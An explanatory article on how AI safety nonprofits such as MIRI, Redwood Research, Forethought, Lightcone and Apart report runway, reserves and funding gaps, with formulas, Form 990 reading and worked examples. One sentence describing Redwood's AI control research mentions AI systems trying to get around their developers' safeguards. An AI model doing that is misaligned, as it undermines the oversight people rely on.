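# How AI safety organizations state their runway, reserves and funding gaps when they raise money

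## What do runway, reserves and funding gap mean, and how are they calculated?

Nonprofit organizations that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, get most of their money from gifts and grants. When they ask the public for money, many of them publish how much they spend in a year, how much they hold, how long it will last and how much more they want. They publish these figures in year-end posts on their own websites and on discussion sites such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, on donation pages, and on Manifund, a website where projects post proposals and anyone can fund them.

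The figures help donors decide whether a gift would change anything. Small donors have few other ways to find out, because a handful of large funds distribute most AI safety money in private. Manifund's *Find funding fast* describes a $1 million grant round in 2026 whose organizers for that reason want to build a public list of donation opportunities with "up-to-date funding needs". Manifund also asks applicants on its project pages how much money they have raised in the last 12 months, and from where. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, answered that it had raised $5.2 million from private donors and institutions.

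### The formulas

Reserves are the money that an organization holds and can spend on its general work, measured at a stated date. Runway is how long those reserves would last at a stated rate of spending:

runway in years = reserves ÷ yearly spending

The funding gap is the difference between the money an organization wants for a stated plan and period and the money it has or firmly expects. When the plan is to hold a certain number of years' spending, the formula is:

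funding gap = (target years × planned yearly budget) − expected reserves

"Expected reserves" here means the money the organization will have at the start of the period if it receives no new money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025) calculated its December 2025 fundraising goal this way, with a two-year target.

An invented organization that will hold $3 million on December 31 and spends $2 million a year has a runway of 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 years, or 18 months. If it wants two years of runway at its current spending, it needs $4 million, so its funding gap is $1 million. If donors fill the gap on January 1 and the organization has no other income, a year later it will have spent $2 million and have 12 months of runway left. It will then need to raise another $2 million to get back to its target. The reserve target affects how much warning the organization has before its money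 runs out, but not how much it spends each year.

Calculating runway is almost entirely arithmetic, but to calculate a funding gap an organization must also choose how many years to cover and how large it plans to be. Appeals vary in how openly they separate these choices. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* gives a single figure, $400,000, for both growing in 2026 and maintaining a target of 12 months of reserves. AI Safety Camp, a remote program for newcomers to the field, priced runway separately. The first $126,000 would pay the basic costs of its next edition, and further funding, up to a total of $180,000, would buy "runway that allows us to plan longer term".

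### One balance, several runways

How long the invented organization's runway is with $3 million depends on how its spending is counted. Suppose it has a baseline budget of $2 million a year, would like to grow to an expansion budget of $3 million a year, and earns $500,000 a year from running courses.

| Yearly spending used | Amount | Runway on $3 million | Gap to two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline budget | $2 million | 18 months | $1 million |
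| Expansion budget | $3 million | 12 months | $3 million |
| Baseline budget minus expected income | $1.5 million | 24 months | none |

All of these are valid answers to "how long will your money last?" The top two rows give gross runway, which is reserves divided by all spending. The bottom row gives net runway, which is reserves divided by the spending that remains after the organization subtracts the income it expects.

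The choice of budget can matter far more than it does in that example. On its Manifund page, the AI Policy Institute reported that its charitable arm spent $1.12 million in 2025, held about $1.8 million, and had a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026. The $1.8 million would last about 19 months at the 2025 rate of spending, but less than six at the rate budgeted for 2026. A donor who calculated runway from 2025 spending would therefore greatly overestimate how long the money would last under the institute's plans.

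Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* gives two budgets for 2026, a baseline of $4.1 million and an expansion budget of $5.1 million. Forethought had enough money to reach mid-December 2026 on the baseline. It asked for $2.4 million to fund the baseline until June 2027, or $3.9 million to fund the expansion until the same month. The $1.5 million difference roughly matches the extra $1 million of spending in 2026 plus half that amount for the first half of 2027. Forethought assumed a constant rate of spending from the end of 2026. The page doesn't give the runway on the expansion budget, but if Forethought spent evenly through 2026, its existing money would run out around the start of October on that budget.

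Net runway counts forecast income, so it is only as reliable as the forecast. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus that it rents out for conferences. In 2025 Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million and brought in about $3.2 million, so donors had to cover only $400,000 of its costs. Lightcone's other projects used about $1.7 million, and it also paid $1 million of mortgage interest deferred from 2024. Its gross spending was therefore $6.3 million and its net spending $3.1 million, and a given sum in the bank would seem to last twice as long when divided by net spending instead of gross. On an older Manifund page, Lightcone stated a yearly budget of $2.7 million after subtracting $1.6 million of projected Lighthaven revenue. If only half of that revenue had come in, it would have needed $3.5 million.

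One-off costs, such as the late interest payment, can also distort estimates of future need. Lightcone expected to need only about $2 million from donors in 2026 to keep the same operations going, so projecting the $3.1 million forward would have overstated the need by about half.

### Money that an organization cannot spend, or does not have yet

A bank balance may include restricted funds, which the donor allows the organization to use only for a named purpose or period. New York Nonprofit Press' *The Key to Long Term Financial Health* (2012) advises nonprofits to track their unrestricted reserves separately, so that they know how much cash they can spend at their own discretion. Suppose $1 million of the invented organization's $3 million is restricted to one research project, which costs $500,000 a year and is already in the $2 million annual budget. Ignoring the restriction gives a runway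 of 18 months. Subtracting the $1 million from reserves but leaving the project's costs in the budget gives 12 months. It is more sensible to subtract both, which leaves $2 million of unrestricted money to cover $1.5 million a year of other spending, or 16 months.

Boards also set money aside, and they can later release it, but they usually cannot lift a donor's restriction. Nonprofit Accounting Basics' *Operating Reserve Ratio* counts only unrestricted money that the board has designated for operations as "reserve". By that definition, an organization with plenty of unrestricted cash but no formal reserve fund has zero months of reserve. AI safety appeals generally use the word more broadly, for unrestricted money whether or not the board has designated it.

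An organization can own valuable property and still have little runway, because it can't pay salaries with property unless it sells it or borrows against it. In December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure had less than a month of runway, despite having Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet. It expected to shut down and begin selling Lighthaven if it could not raise $1.4 million or get firm promises of more. It could mortgage a building it owned next door, but it estimated that this would cost around $70,000 a year in interest and another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income because of limits on how it could use the building.

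Pledges are promises that the donor has not yet paid. Firm pledges belong in the gap formula because they reduce what the organization still has to raise, but they are not reserves until the money arrives. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI described its year's fundraising as "commitments", so readers can't assume it had $30 million in the bank. Timing also affects the totals of ordinary fundraisers, though to a lesser degree. Under accrual accounting, an organization records a gift in the period it belongs to, even if the money comes later. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI's first count of direct donations, in January 2026, was just over $1.6 million. The count reached $1.8 million after staff added pledges, mailed checks, employer matches and other gifts that came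 in during early 2026 but applied to December.

With a matching grant, a funder pays only in proportion to what other donors give, up to a limit. If the invented organization has a gap of $1 million and a one-to-one match on the first $300,000, other donors need to give $700,000 to close the gap. If they give only $200,000, the funder adds $200,000 and the remaining gap is $600,000. An organization that counted the full match as money in hand would understate the gap by $100,000. The value of a match also depends on its rate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that supports many AI safety groups, offered Lightcone Infrastructure a match of 12.5% on up to $2.6 million of donations, worth at most $325,000. Lightcone would still have needed nearly $1.8 million from other donors to end up with $2 million.

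Other grants have conditions that the recipient can meet without other donors. One example is Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes a base of $108 million plus $52 million conditional on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* confirms the total and describes it as the funder's largest AI safety grant. The total is about 50% larger than the base, and the base includes a small budget for grants to others, which will not extend Resolution's own runway.

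### What an outsider can check on Form 990

Form 990 is an annual return that many US nonprofits file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), most tax-exempt organizations with gross receipts of at least $200,000 or total assets of at least $500,000 must file the full form and let the public inspect it. The form shows total expenses for the year, cash at year-end, debts, and net assets, meaning what the organization owns minus what it owes. Donors' names mostly stay private, so readers often can't tell from the return whether one funder supplies most of the money.

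An organization's annual IRS return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after its accounting year ends, which is May 15 for an organization on the calendar year, and the IRS grants an extension automatically on request. Someone who read an appeal in December 2025 could therefore at best compare it with the 2024 return, whose closing balance was almost a year old by then.

Net assets are also not cash, and dividing them by yearly spending can give an absurd runway. Suppose an organization has a building on its books at $20 million, a $17 million mortgage and $1 million in cash, and spends $3 million a year. Its net assets are $4 million, which looks like 16 months. Philanthropy New York's *Understanding Financial Health Using the IRS Form 990* has a worksheet that corrects for this by calculating liquid unrestricted net assets, or LUNA, from the balance sheet in Part X of the form:

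LUNA = net assets without donor restrictions (line 27) − land, buildings and equipment (line 10c) + mortgages (line 23)

months of LUNA = LUNA ÷ (total yearly expenses ÷ 12)

The mortgage goes back in because it has already reduced net assets once, and subtracting the whole building without it would count the debt twice. For the organization with the building, LUNA is 4 − 20 + 17 = $1 million, or four months, which matches its cash. The worksheet has a second measure, months of cash, which is simply lines 1 and 2 divided by monthly expenses. It is worth working out both. Cash may include restricted money, which LUNA leaves out, while LUNA may include unrestricted pledges that nobody has paid yet, since filers report pledges and grants receivable as assets on line 3. One trap for anyone who uses an old copy: the version by Fiscal Management Associates (2016)|

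*Understanding Components of Net Assets Using the IRS Form 990* takes temporarily restricted money from line 28 and permanently restricted money from line 29, but filers who follow the usual accounting standard now enter both on line 28.

Multi-year grants distort reported income. Under the accounting standard ASC 958, an organization that receives a grant payable over several years reports the grant's present value as revenue in the first year and only small adjustments in later years. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025) give the same rule in a worked example. A group that spends $1 million a year and whose only income is a three-year, $3 million grant will show a surplus of roughly $2 million in the first year, then a deficit of roughly $1 million in each of the next two, although nothing about its finances has changed. A reader who saw only one of these returns might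 think the group needed no money or was collapsing, depending on the year. The IRS accepts this treatment but does not require it, so it helps to check Part XII of Form 990, where the filer states its accounting method.

Some projects don't file their own Form 990 because they are under fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and manages a project's money and reports it only as part of the charity's own totals. Lightcone worked this way under the Center for Applied Rationality before it became a separate charity. Grant Thornton's *Treasury and IRS signal Form 990 revisions and expanded scrutiny* reports that in late April 2026 the US government announced plans to revise the form, partly to get better disclosure of such arrangements.

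Published audited accounts can fill in some of what Form 990 leaves out. US nonprofits' financial statements disclose the financial assets available for general spending over the next 12 months, which is close to what an appeal means by reserves. In an example from the accounting firm PwC, endowment money that a board has released for spending counts only if the board approved it before the balance sheet date and the donors' restrictions allow it. Audits are not much quicker than tax returns, though. The Future of Life Institute's auditors signed their report in *2025 Audited Financial Statements* (2026) on June 16, 2026, five and a half months after the year ended.

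An outsider can therefore check past spending and reserves, but only after a delay. Neither document gives the planned budget or the number of years to cover, which together often determine the size of the gap, so donors have to rely on what the organization tells them about both.

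## How has MIRI stated its figures, and what happened afterwards?

MIRI, founded in 2000, is one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits. Until about 2022 it mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. It now tries to persuade governments and the public to stop the race to build such AI. For more than a decade it has explained how it sets its fundraising targets, and outsiders can check some of its forecasts against its audited accounts.

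### From one year of runway to two

In summer 2015, Nate Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, set five fundraising targets. The first three, $250,000, $500,000 and $1.5 million, would each fund faster hiring while keeping a 12-month runway. The fourth, $3 million, would also begin to lengthen the runway, and the fifth, $6 million, would fund a second research team. Donors gave $631,957, enough for the second target. The 2016 fundraiser raised $589,248, $160,000 short of its target, but MIRI reported that donors made up the shortfall in November and December.

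MIRI (2017) raised the runway it aimed for to 18 months because it had grown. It expected its budget to rise from $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. If it grew as planned, its reserves and one promised grant payment would leave it with about nine months of runway at the start of 2019. It also assumed that about a third of the gifts it would receive before then would arrive during the December 2017 fundraiser. It left large surprise gifts out of this estimate, since it thought it unwise to rely on them. A reader can roughly reconstruct the second of its three targets, $850,000, from these numbers:

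money needed by January 2019 = 9 more months at $3.5 million a year ≈ $2.6 million

share expected in December 2017 = $2.6 million ÷ 3 ≈ $875,000

The target was therefore about a third of what MIRI hoped to raise over the following 13 months, and a donor who took it for the whole funding gap would have badly underestimated how much MIRI needed. Reaching the lowest target, $625,000, would pay for the planned growth in 2018 but not in 2019, and reaching the highest, $1.25 million, would let MIRI hire about twice as fast. Donations and expected matching funds passed all three targets before the end of December.

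A year later MIRI (2018) used a simpler rule. Its main target of $500,000 was what it expected to spend the next year if it didn't speed up its growth, minus what it had already raised that year. The formula leaves out reserves, but an organization that starts the year with 12 months' spending in the bank and raises enough to cover the next year's budget will end the year with 12 months' spending again. MIRI raised $946,981 from 345 donors, well above the main target but short of a second target of $1.2 million for faster growth. MIRI (2019) then asked for $1 million to keep growing. It raised $601,120, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020).

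MIRI did not run another fundraiser for six years, mainly because it received very large gifts. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes two of these gifts, $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $4.4 million from Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. That November, MIRI (2021) announced it would not hold a formal fundraiser. The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025.

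### The $16 million of December 2024

MIRI planned to return to fundraising in 2024 but decided against it (MIRI, 2024). It expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, and it generally aimed for at least two. It had spent less than expected, and its reserves, mostly in stocks and bonds, had gained value. It forecast spending of $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. At that rate $16 million would last 27 to 30 months, so "just over two years" must have allowed for higher spending in 2026.

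MIRI's *Form 990* (2025) for 2024 shows net assets of $15.2 million, about 5% below the $16 million it had forecast. MIRI's *Financial Statements*, which its auditors signed in July 2026, allow a closer comparison. At the end of 2024 MIRI had about $15 million in cash, investments, cryptocurrency and promised gifts, $1 million less than forecast. It spent nearly $6.5 million that year, compared with a forecast of $5.6 million. MIRI made both forecasts in December, when it had already spent most of the year's money, so the differences may only reflect items that it counted differently from its auditors. For example, the accounts include AI Impacts, a research project with its own restricted funds.

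Donor restrictions make a much larger difference. At the end of 2024, they applied to more than $6 million of MIRI's net assets. LUNA, which leaves out restricted money and equipment, comes to $8.7 million, or 16 months of spending at the 2024 rate. But nearly all the restricted money was restricted only in when MIRI could spend it, and most of it was probably the last part of the 2021 gift, which became available on January 1, 2025. It was reasonable for MIRI to count that money toward its runway. Applying the LUNA formula without checking when the restrictions ended would have underestimated the runway by at least eight months.

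The Form 990 also shows how quickly MIRI was using up the earlier gifts. It received about $596,000 in gifts and grants in 2024. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's public database of nonprofit tax returns, lists total revenue of $1.53 million and expenses of $6.51 million.

### The December 2025 appeal

A year later, MIRI (2025) expected to finish December with $10 million if it raised nothing more, after spending about $7.1 million in 2025. Its median forecast for 2026 was $8 million, and it thought that spending could exceed $10 million if it hired quickly and took on large projects. It wanted enough for two years at the median:

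funding gap = (2 × $8 million) − $10 million = $6 million

In its newsletter of December 2, MIRI (2025) gave the same position in months. It had enough for 15 months, and a successful fundraiser would raise that to 24. Both figures depend on the $8 million budget:

| Yearly spending used | Runway on $10 million | Gap to two years |
|---|---|---|
| $7.1 million (2025 estimate) | 17 months | $4.2 million |
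| $8 million (2026 median) | 15 months | $6 million |
| $10 million (2026 upper end) | 12 months | $10 million |

MIRI wants to hold two years of spending in reserve, so each extra $1 million of yearly spending adds $2 million to the gap. The planned increase in spending therefore accounts for about $1.8 million of the $6 million gap. The bottom row matches MIRI's stretch target of $10 million, which together with its existing $10 million would cover two years at $10 million a year. MIRI said that meeting the stretch target would let it hire and experiment much faster while keeping two years of runway.

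If MIRI had raised none of the $6 million, it could still have spent $8 million in 2026 and had $2 million left, enough for the first three months of 2027. The more immediate question was how much to grow, and MIRI was unsure, partly for budgetary reasons, whether it would hire one or two new people for its communications team or many more. The median budget already included $600,000 to $1 million for new staff across the organization. MIRI divided the budget into $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which add up to slightly more than $8 million because of rounding. For 2019 to 2024 it gave only a range for yearly spending, from $5.4 million to $7.7 million, and a commenter on its appeal asked for budgets for the last several years.

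The Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match the first $1.6 million of donations one-to-one if they arrived before December 31. MIRI counted the full match toward its target, which left $4.4 million for donors to give.

### What MIRI received

Donors gave $1,802,437, which secured the whole match and brought the total to $3,402,437, or 56.7% of the target. (In one place MIRI gives the total as $3,409,437, but the donations and the match add up to the lower figure.) The fundraiser had about 350 donors, almost the same as in 2018, but the average gift was nearly twice as large. About 155 returning donors provided 62% of the money.

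About 71% of the money arrived on or after December 25, including $582,427 on December 31 alone. MIRI had received only $514,853 before December 25, so a fundraiser's progress bar can be misleading in mid-December. The match may have contributed to the late surge, since MIRI described donors rallying at the end to secure all of it, and its first count in January was only just over $1.6 million. But American donors also have a tax reason to give before the year ends, so the timing doesn't show how much extra money the match attracted.

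With $3.4 million added to the expected $10 million, MIRI would have had about 20 months of runway at its median budget. It was $2.6 million short of its target and expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet the target. Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. The table below adds each sum to the $10 million MIRI expected to hold and excludes spending after December 31.

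| Money added | Reserves afterwards | Runway at $8 million a year | Runway at $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.0 million | 15 months | 12 months |
| $1.8 million from the fundraiser's donors | $11.8 million | 18 months | 14 months |
| $1.6 million match | $13.4 million | 20 months | 16 months |
| $2.9 million anonymous gift | $16.3 million | 24 months | 20 months |
| $10 million from Moskovitz | $26.3 million | 39 months | 32 months |

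MIRI received about $16.3 million in new money, well above its stretch target. Moskovitz gave about 61%, and the fundraiser's roughly 350 donors gave 11%. Within a few months of the December appeal, MIRI had received about $10 million more than it needed to cover two years' spending at the median budget. A donor who read the appeal at that point, without the update, would have thought MIRI was still $6 million short.

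The stated gap also seems to have influenced the size of the anonymous gift, since the donor offered the money to meet the goal. If the donor would have filled whatever gap remained, part of what smaller donors gave in December only reduced this donor's gift. MIRI did not say whether the donor would have done so, or whether the fundraiser influenced Moskovitz.

### Did the reserves triple?

MIRI wrote that the fundraiser and the later gifts had "roughly tripled our reserves", but it did not publish the new balance. The reserves started at $10 million. The known gifts bring them to about $26.3 million, or 2.6 times that amount, before subtracting what MIRI had spent by the time it published the update. "Roughly tripled" is therefore a generous rounding, unless MIRI also had investment gains or gifts that it didn't mention.

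MIRI's audited accounts support the lower estimate. They show $11.95 million available for general spending within a year of December 31, 2025. That balance includes December donations but apparently not the $1.6 million match, which is larger than either the grants ($818,454) or the contributions ($1.47 million) MIRI recorded for the whole year. Adding the match and the two later gifts to $11.95 million gives about $26.5 million, close to the total in the table.

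The accounts also suggest that the forecast of $10 million in reserves was about right, even though MIRI's expenses for 2025 were $7.66 million instead of $7.1 million. Audited expenses exceeded MIRI's December estimate for the second year in a row. MIRI also earned $1.79 million on its investments in 2025, more than it recorded in contributions. But at the end of the year it had $9.3 million in what the accounts class as equity securities, and a 20% fall in their value would have cost it about $1.9 million, or nearly three months of runway at the median budget.

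### Late 2026

In early December 2026, none of the post summaries on MIRI's updates page mentioned a 2026 fundraiser or a new reserve figure. The newest posts included policy memos, a giveaway of 1,000 e-books and the launch of AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis. MIRI had opened its previous fundraiser by December 2, 2025.

Donors can still roughly estimate MIRI's funding gap. If MIRI spends $8 million in 2026 and has no income beyond the gifts already described, it will end the year with about $18.5 million. That would last 28 months at $8 million a year or 22 months at $10 million. By its own two-year rule, MIRI would have no gap on the smaller budget and a gap of about $1.5 million on the larger one.

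## What do Redwood Research and other organizations disclose?

Redwood Research, a nonprofit started in 2021, is best known for its work on AI control, which means using powerful AI systems safely even if they try to get around their developers' safeguards. Unlike MIRI, it does not seem to publish what it plans to spend, how long its money will last or how much more it wants. In November 2026, its home page described its research and its advice to governments and AI companies, but gave no budget, runway or fundraising target. *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a page on the charity-rating site Charity Navigator, gives Redwood full marks on three accountability measures and zero on a fourth because Redwood does not post its tax return on its website. The returns are still public, and outsiders can learn a lot from them and from reports of large grants.

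### Why Redwood's revenue fell to $22,060

ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* has figures from Redwood's first four Form 990s:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.9 million |
| 2023 | $10.0 million | $12.6 million | $8.3 million |
| 2024 | $22,060 | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

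Redwood had $6.5 million in net assets at the end of 2024, despite its low revenue that year. Revenue measures only the new money that an organization records in a year, not its existing reserves. At Redwood's 2024 rate of spending, its net assets would have lasted about 27 months, until March 2027. ProPublica's summary doesn't separate cash from unpaid pledges, or restricted money from unrestricted, so the usable runway may have been shorter.

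Redwood's revenue is uneven partly because it gets a few large grants that each cover more than a year. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave Redwood $10.7 million for 18 months of general support. Redwood seems to have recorded the whole grant in 2022, because its contributions that year were $11.97 million, which equals the grant plus the $1.27 million Redwood had received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An 18-month grant that began in 2022 would have paid for work until between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

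*Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay about who pays for independent scrutiny of AI companies, opens with the fall in Redwood's revenue from $10 million to $22,060. It says the end of a grant cycle might explain the fall, but treats it as a sign that the funding is fragile. It also says Redwood's assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. ProPublica's figures show that this fall took place in a single year, when Redwood's liabilities also fell by $3.6 million, so its net assets fell by only $1.8 million. That is about $1.1 million less than the $2.9 million by which expenses exceeded revenue, so the return must include another adjustment, which the summary doesn't explain.

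The essay's estimate that Open Philanthropy had given Redwood about $25 million in total is better evidence of fragility. If all of that arrived from 2021 to 2024, it was about 70% of the $35.3 million in contributions that Redwood recorded in those years. Redwood advises AI companies, but its 2024 return shows no revenue from services, so subtracting earned income from its expenses would not have lengthened its runway.

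Redwood had already lost one large grant. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, awarded Redwood $6.6 million but paid none of it, because FTX collapsed in November 2022. The grant would have covered about six months of Redwood's spending at the time.

### Redwood's changing size

Apart from the 2024 drop, Redwood's spending has changed even more than its income, so its past spending is a poor guide to its runway. Its net assets at the end of 2021 equaled 59 months of that year's spending, but only 11 months at the 2022 rate, because spending rose more than fivefold. At the end of 2023, past spending would have understated the runway instead. Net assets then equaled eight months of that year's spending, but 34 months at the much lower 2024 rate.

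About a third of Redwood's early funding went to Constellation, a shared office it ran for AI safety organizations. The 2022 return lists a head of Constellation operations among Redwood's best-paid staff, and the 2024 return lists nobody in that role. Redwood also lost many of its researchers, and its spending on salaries fell from $5.1 million in 2022 to about $740,000 in 2024. An outsider could not tell from the totals alone how much of the fall in spending came from giving up the office and how much from doing less research.

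The next known grant was much larger, at $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. That is about as much as Redwood's total revenue from 2021 to 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* appeared at least six months after the grant but does not mention it. It reported the latest revenue figure correctly, but its readers would still have had a badly outdated picture of Redwood's finances.

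The new grant doesn't reveal Redwood's runway either. Smith does not say how many years it covers. A headline in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes Redwood as running on the grant, but doesn't give the number of years either. The money would last more than 12 years at Redwood's 2024 rate of spending, but less than three at its 2022 rate. Coefficient Giving presumably expects Redwood to grow, since few funders would pay for 12 years of work in advance. If the grant is unconditional and Redwood follows the usual accounting standard, its 2025 return could show about 1,600 times as much revenue as its 2024 return. A donor who saw only the 2025 return could make the opposite mistake and assume that Redwood receives that much every year.

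FAR.AI raised a similar sum in 2025. In mid-January 2026, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* gave the year's total and named the main funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An announcement like this doesn't state a runway, but donors can learn about new money from it long before the tax return comes out.

### Three appeals with very different deadlines

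Organizations that do ask the public for money usually say more about what will happen if they don't get it. Lightcone Infrastructure, Forethought and Apart Research (which runs AI safety research hackathons) all appealed publicly for money in 2025. The figures for Apart come from *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum that summarizes Apart's Manifund page.

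| Organization | Amount sought | If it raised nothing | If it raised the full amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $2 million | Less than a month of runway, then closure | Enough for 2026 |
| Forethought, baseline | $2.4 million | Enough until mid-December 2026 | Enough until June 2027 |
| Forethought, expansion | $3.9 million | Enough until about October 2026 | Enough until June 2027 |
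| Apart Research | $954,800 | Possible closure or deep cuts | About 12 months |

(The October date is an estimate that assumes Forethought would spend evenly through the year.)

A gift to Lightcone in December 2025 would help pay its bills the next month, while a gift to Forethought's baseline would mostly pay for work a year later, so a donor to Forethought has more time to see whether someone else fills the gap. An organization that wants to hire researchers still has good reason to raise money well before it runs out, since candidates may not want a job that could disappear within months.

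#### Forethought

Forethought's baseline request was $2.4 million for the six and a half months from mid-December 2026 to the end of June 2027. At the baseline budget of $4.1 million a year, that period would cost about $2.2 million. The difference probably comes from hiring. Forethought expected to hire at least three researchers and based its 2027 forecast on its spending rate at the end of 2026, which would be higher than the year's average if it hired people during the year. The request implies a rate of about $4.4 million a year, 8% above the baseline budget. The expansion request implies a similar increase over the expansion budget, so the two requests are consistent with each other.

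Forethought also said that its baseline budget would support the equivalent of 12.9 full-time staff and its expansion budget 16.0. The extra $1 million a year would therefore fund about three more positions, at roughly $320,000 each including program expenses and overhead. Some of the money would support visiting fellows, grants and other work in the field, so the per-position figure isn't a measure of salaries.

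By early December 2026, Forethought was less than two weeks from the date when its existing money would have run out. A new donor therefore can't learn much from the original gap without knowing how much Forethought has raised since. The $5.2 million it reported on Manifund is more than even the larger request, but may include gifts already counted in calculating the gap. In a separate post, Forethought said that Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had endorsed it and were recommending it to donors they knew, so an open gap did not mean that these funders had rejected it.

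#### Lightcone

Lightcone Infrastructure expected to need $2 million a year, so its shutdown threshold of $1.4 million would last more than eight months. The threshold was therefore Lightcone's judgment of how much it needed to keep going and try to raise the rest later, not the amount at which it would immediately run out of money. An organization in this position has to decide whether to close before its account is empty, because it may need to pay staff while it winds down, and a rushed sale of a large campus could fetch a poor price.

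The threshold gives donors information that a single target would not. If Lightcone had raised $1.5 million, it would have been $500,000 short of what it needed for the year but would have avoided the outcome it warned about most urgently. A donor who saw only the $2 million target might have thought the appeal had simply failed.

Lightcone has also had to explain why its past spending was a misleading guide to its future needs. In an earlier breakdown, from a period when FTX money paid for much of its work, it reported spending $10.5 million in a year. This included $6.25 million for renovating its campus. Lightcone suggested spreading that cost over five to seven years, which would reduce the year's figure to between $5.1 million and $5.5 million. Even that was more than Lightcone would need in future, because it had since made large cuts.

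#### Apart

Apart wanted $954,800 within 21 days. As *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* sets out, the money would pay for:

- $691,200 in compensation for the equivalent of eight full-time staff
- $156,000 in program costs, such as research software, lab infrastructure and conference travel
- $107,600 in indirect costs and fiscal sponsorship

The total comes to about $80,000 a month. Apart planned to reduce its budget if it raised less, and the question gives the example of $500,000, which would last about six months. That matches the monthly cost of the full team, so a six-month runway could mean keeping all eight people. Making the same money last 12 months would mean keeping about half of them and doing less work each month.

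Apart asked for its entire budget for the year, so the request seems to have been based on Apart having almost no reserves and no other income on the way. The question in the title was therefore reasonable. Salaries are predictable, and an organization can normally see a shortfall of this size coming several months ahead. It might still face a sudden crisis if a funder declined to renew a grant or paid late, or if another donor it had counted on didn't step in. A late payment might need only a short-term loan, but a decision not to renew could reflect doubts about the work, which a donor would want to know about.

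Tax returns would have been little help because Apart was under fiscal sponsorship. Donors depended on Apart to tell them how much money it held and why it had run short. An appeal can therefore include an accurate line-by-line budget and still omit the most important information.

The 21-day deadline also left little time to apply elsewhere. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a postmortem that the founder of Coordinal Research, another AI safety project, published in May 2026. The founder complained of six-month grant cycles with no contact in between, and of living on personal savings while waiting. Coefficient Giving turned down Coordinal's request for $1 million. An organization that starts fundraising with six months of runway may have time for only one such application, and one with three weeks has to rely on donors who decide much faster.

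### Appeals that combine or count money differently

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent large-scale suffering from advanced AI, asked for $400,000 partly to hire a community coordinator and expand its empirical and conceptual research and community-building, and partly to keep 12 months of reserves. If the center already had 12 months of reserves and other income covered its existing costs, the $400,000 would pay for only $200,000 of extra spending in 2026, because the other $200,000 would be needed to maintain 12 months of reserves at its new size. If it started with less than 12 months of reserves, even less would be available for growth.

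Fundraising pages can also make an appeal look much less successful than it is. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI systems' offensive capabilities, such as hacking, has a page on the donation site Every.org titled *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world*. At one point the page showed $52,667 raised and a "next milestone" of $75,000, alongside a one-to-one match on up to $1.1 million, which would bring Palisade $2.2 million in total if donors used all of it. The amount raised was less than 5% of the match, but Every.org's counter doesn't include money that Palisade received elsewhere. The $75,000 milestone is also far below the amount that could be matched, so it is better to treat it as a marker on the progress bar than as a funding gap.

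## How should donors read these figures, and how large should reserves be?

People who advise donors on AI safety have mostly used runway to measure urgency. From 2016 to 2021, one reviewer published an annual comparison of AI safety organizations that judged each one's research against its budget. The reviewer then divided the organization's cash and pledged funding by its planned spending for the next year. The last column below applies that method to five organizations from the 2021 edition, and the column before it divides by their 2021 spending instead.

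| Organization | Cash and pledges | Runway at 2021 spending | Runway at planned 2022 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $11 million | 8.8 years | 6.3 years |
| 80,000 Hours | $6.6 million | 2.2 years | 1.8 years |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $600,000 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $2.4 million | 1.0 years | 1.2 years |
| AI Safety Support | $440,000 | 2.6 years | 0.7 years |

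AI Safety Support had the second-longest runway by past spending but the shortest by planned spending, because it planned to spend nearly four times as much in 2022. An organization's need for money can therefore look more urgent just because it plans to grow. A donor has to decide whether the growth is worth funding before treating the short runway as a reason to give.

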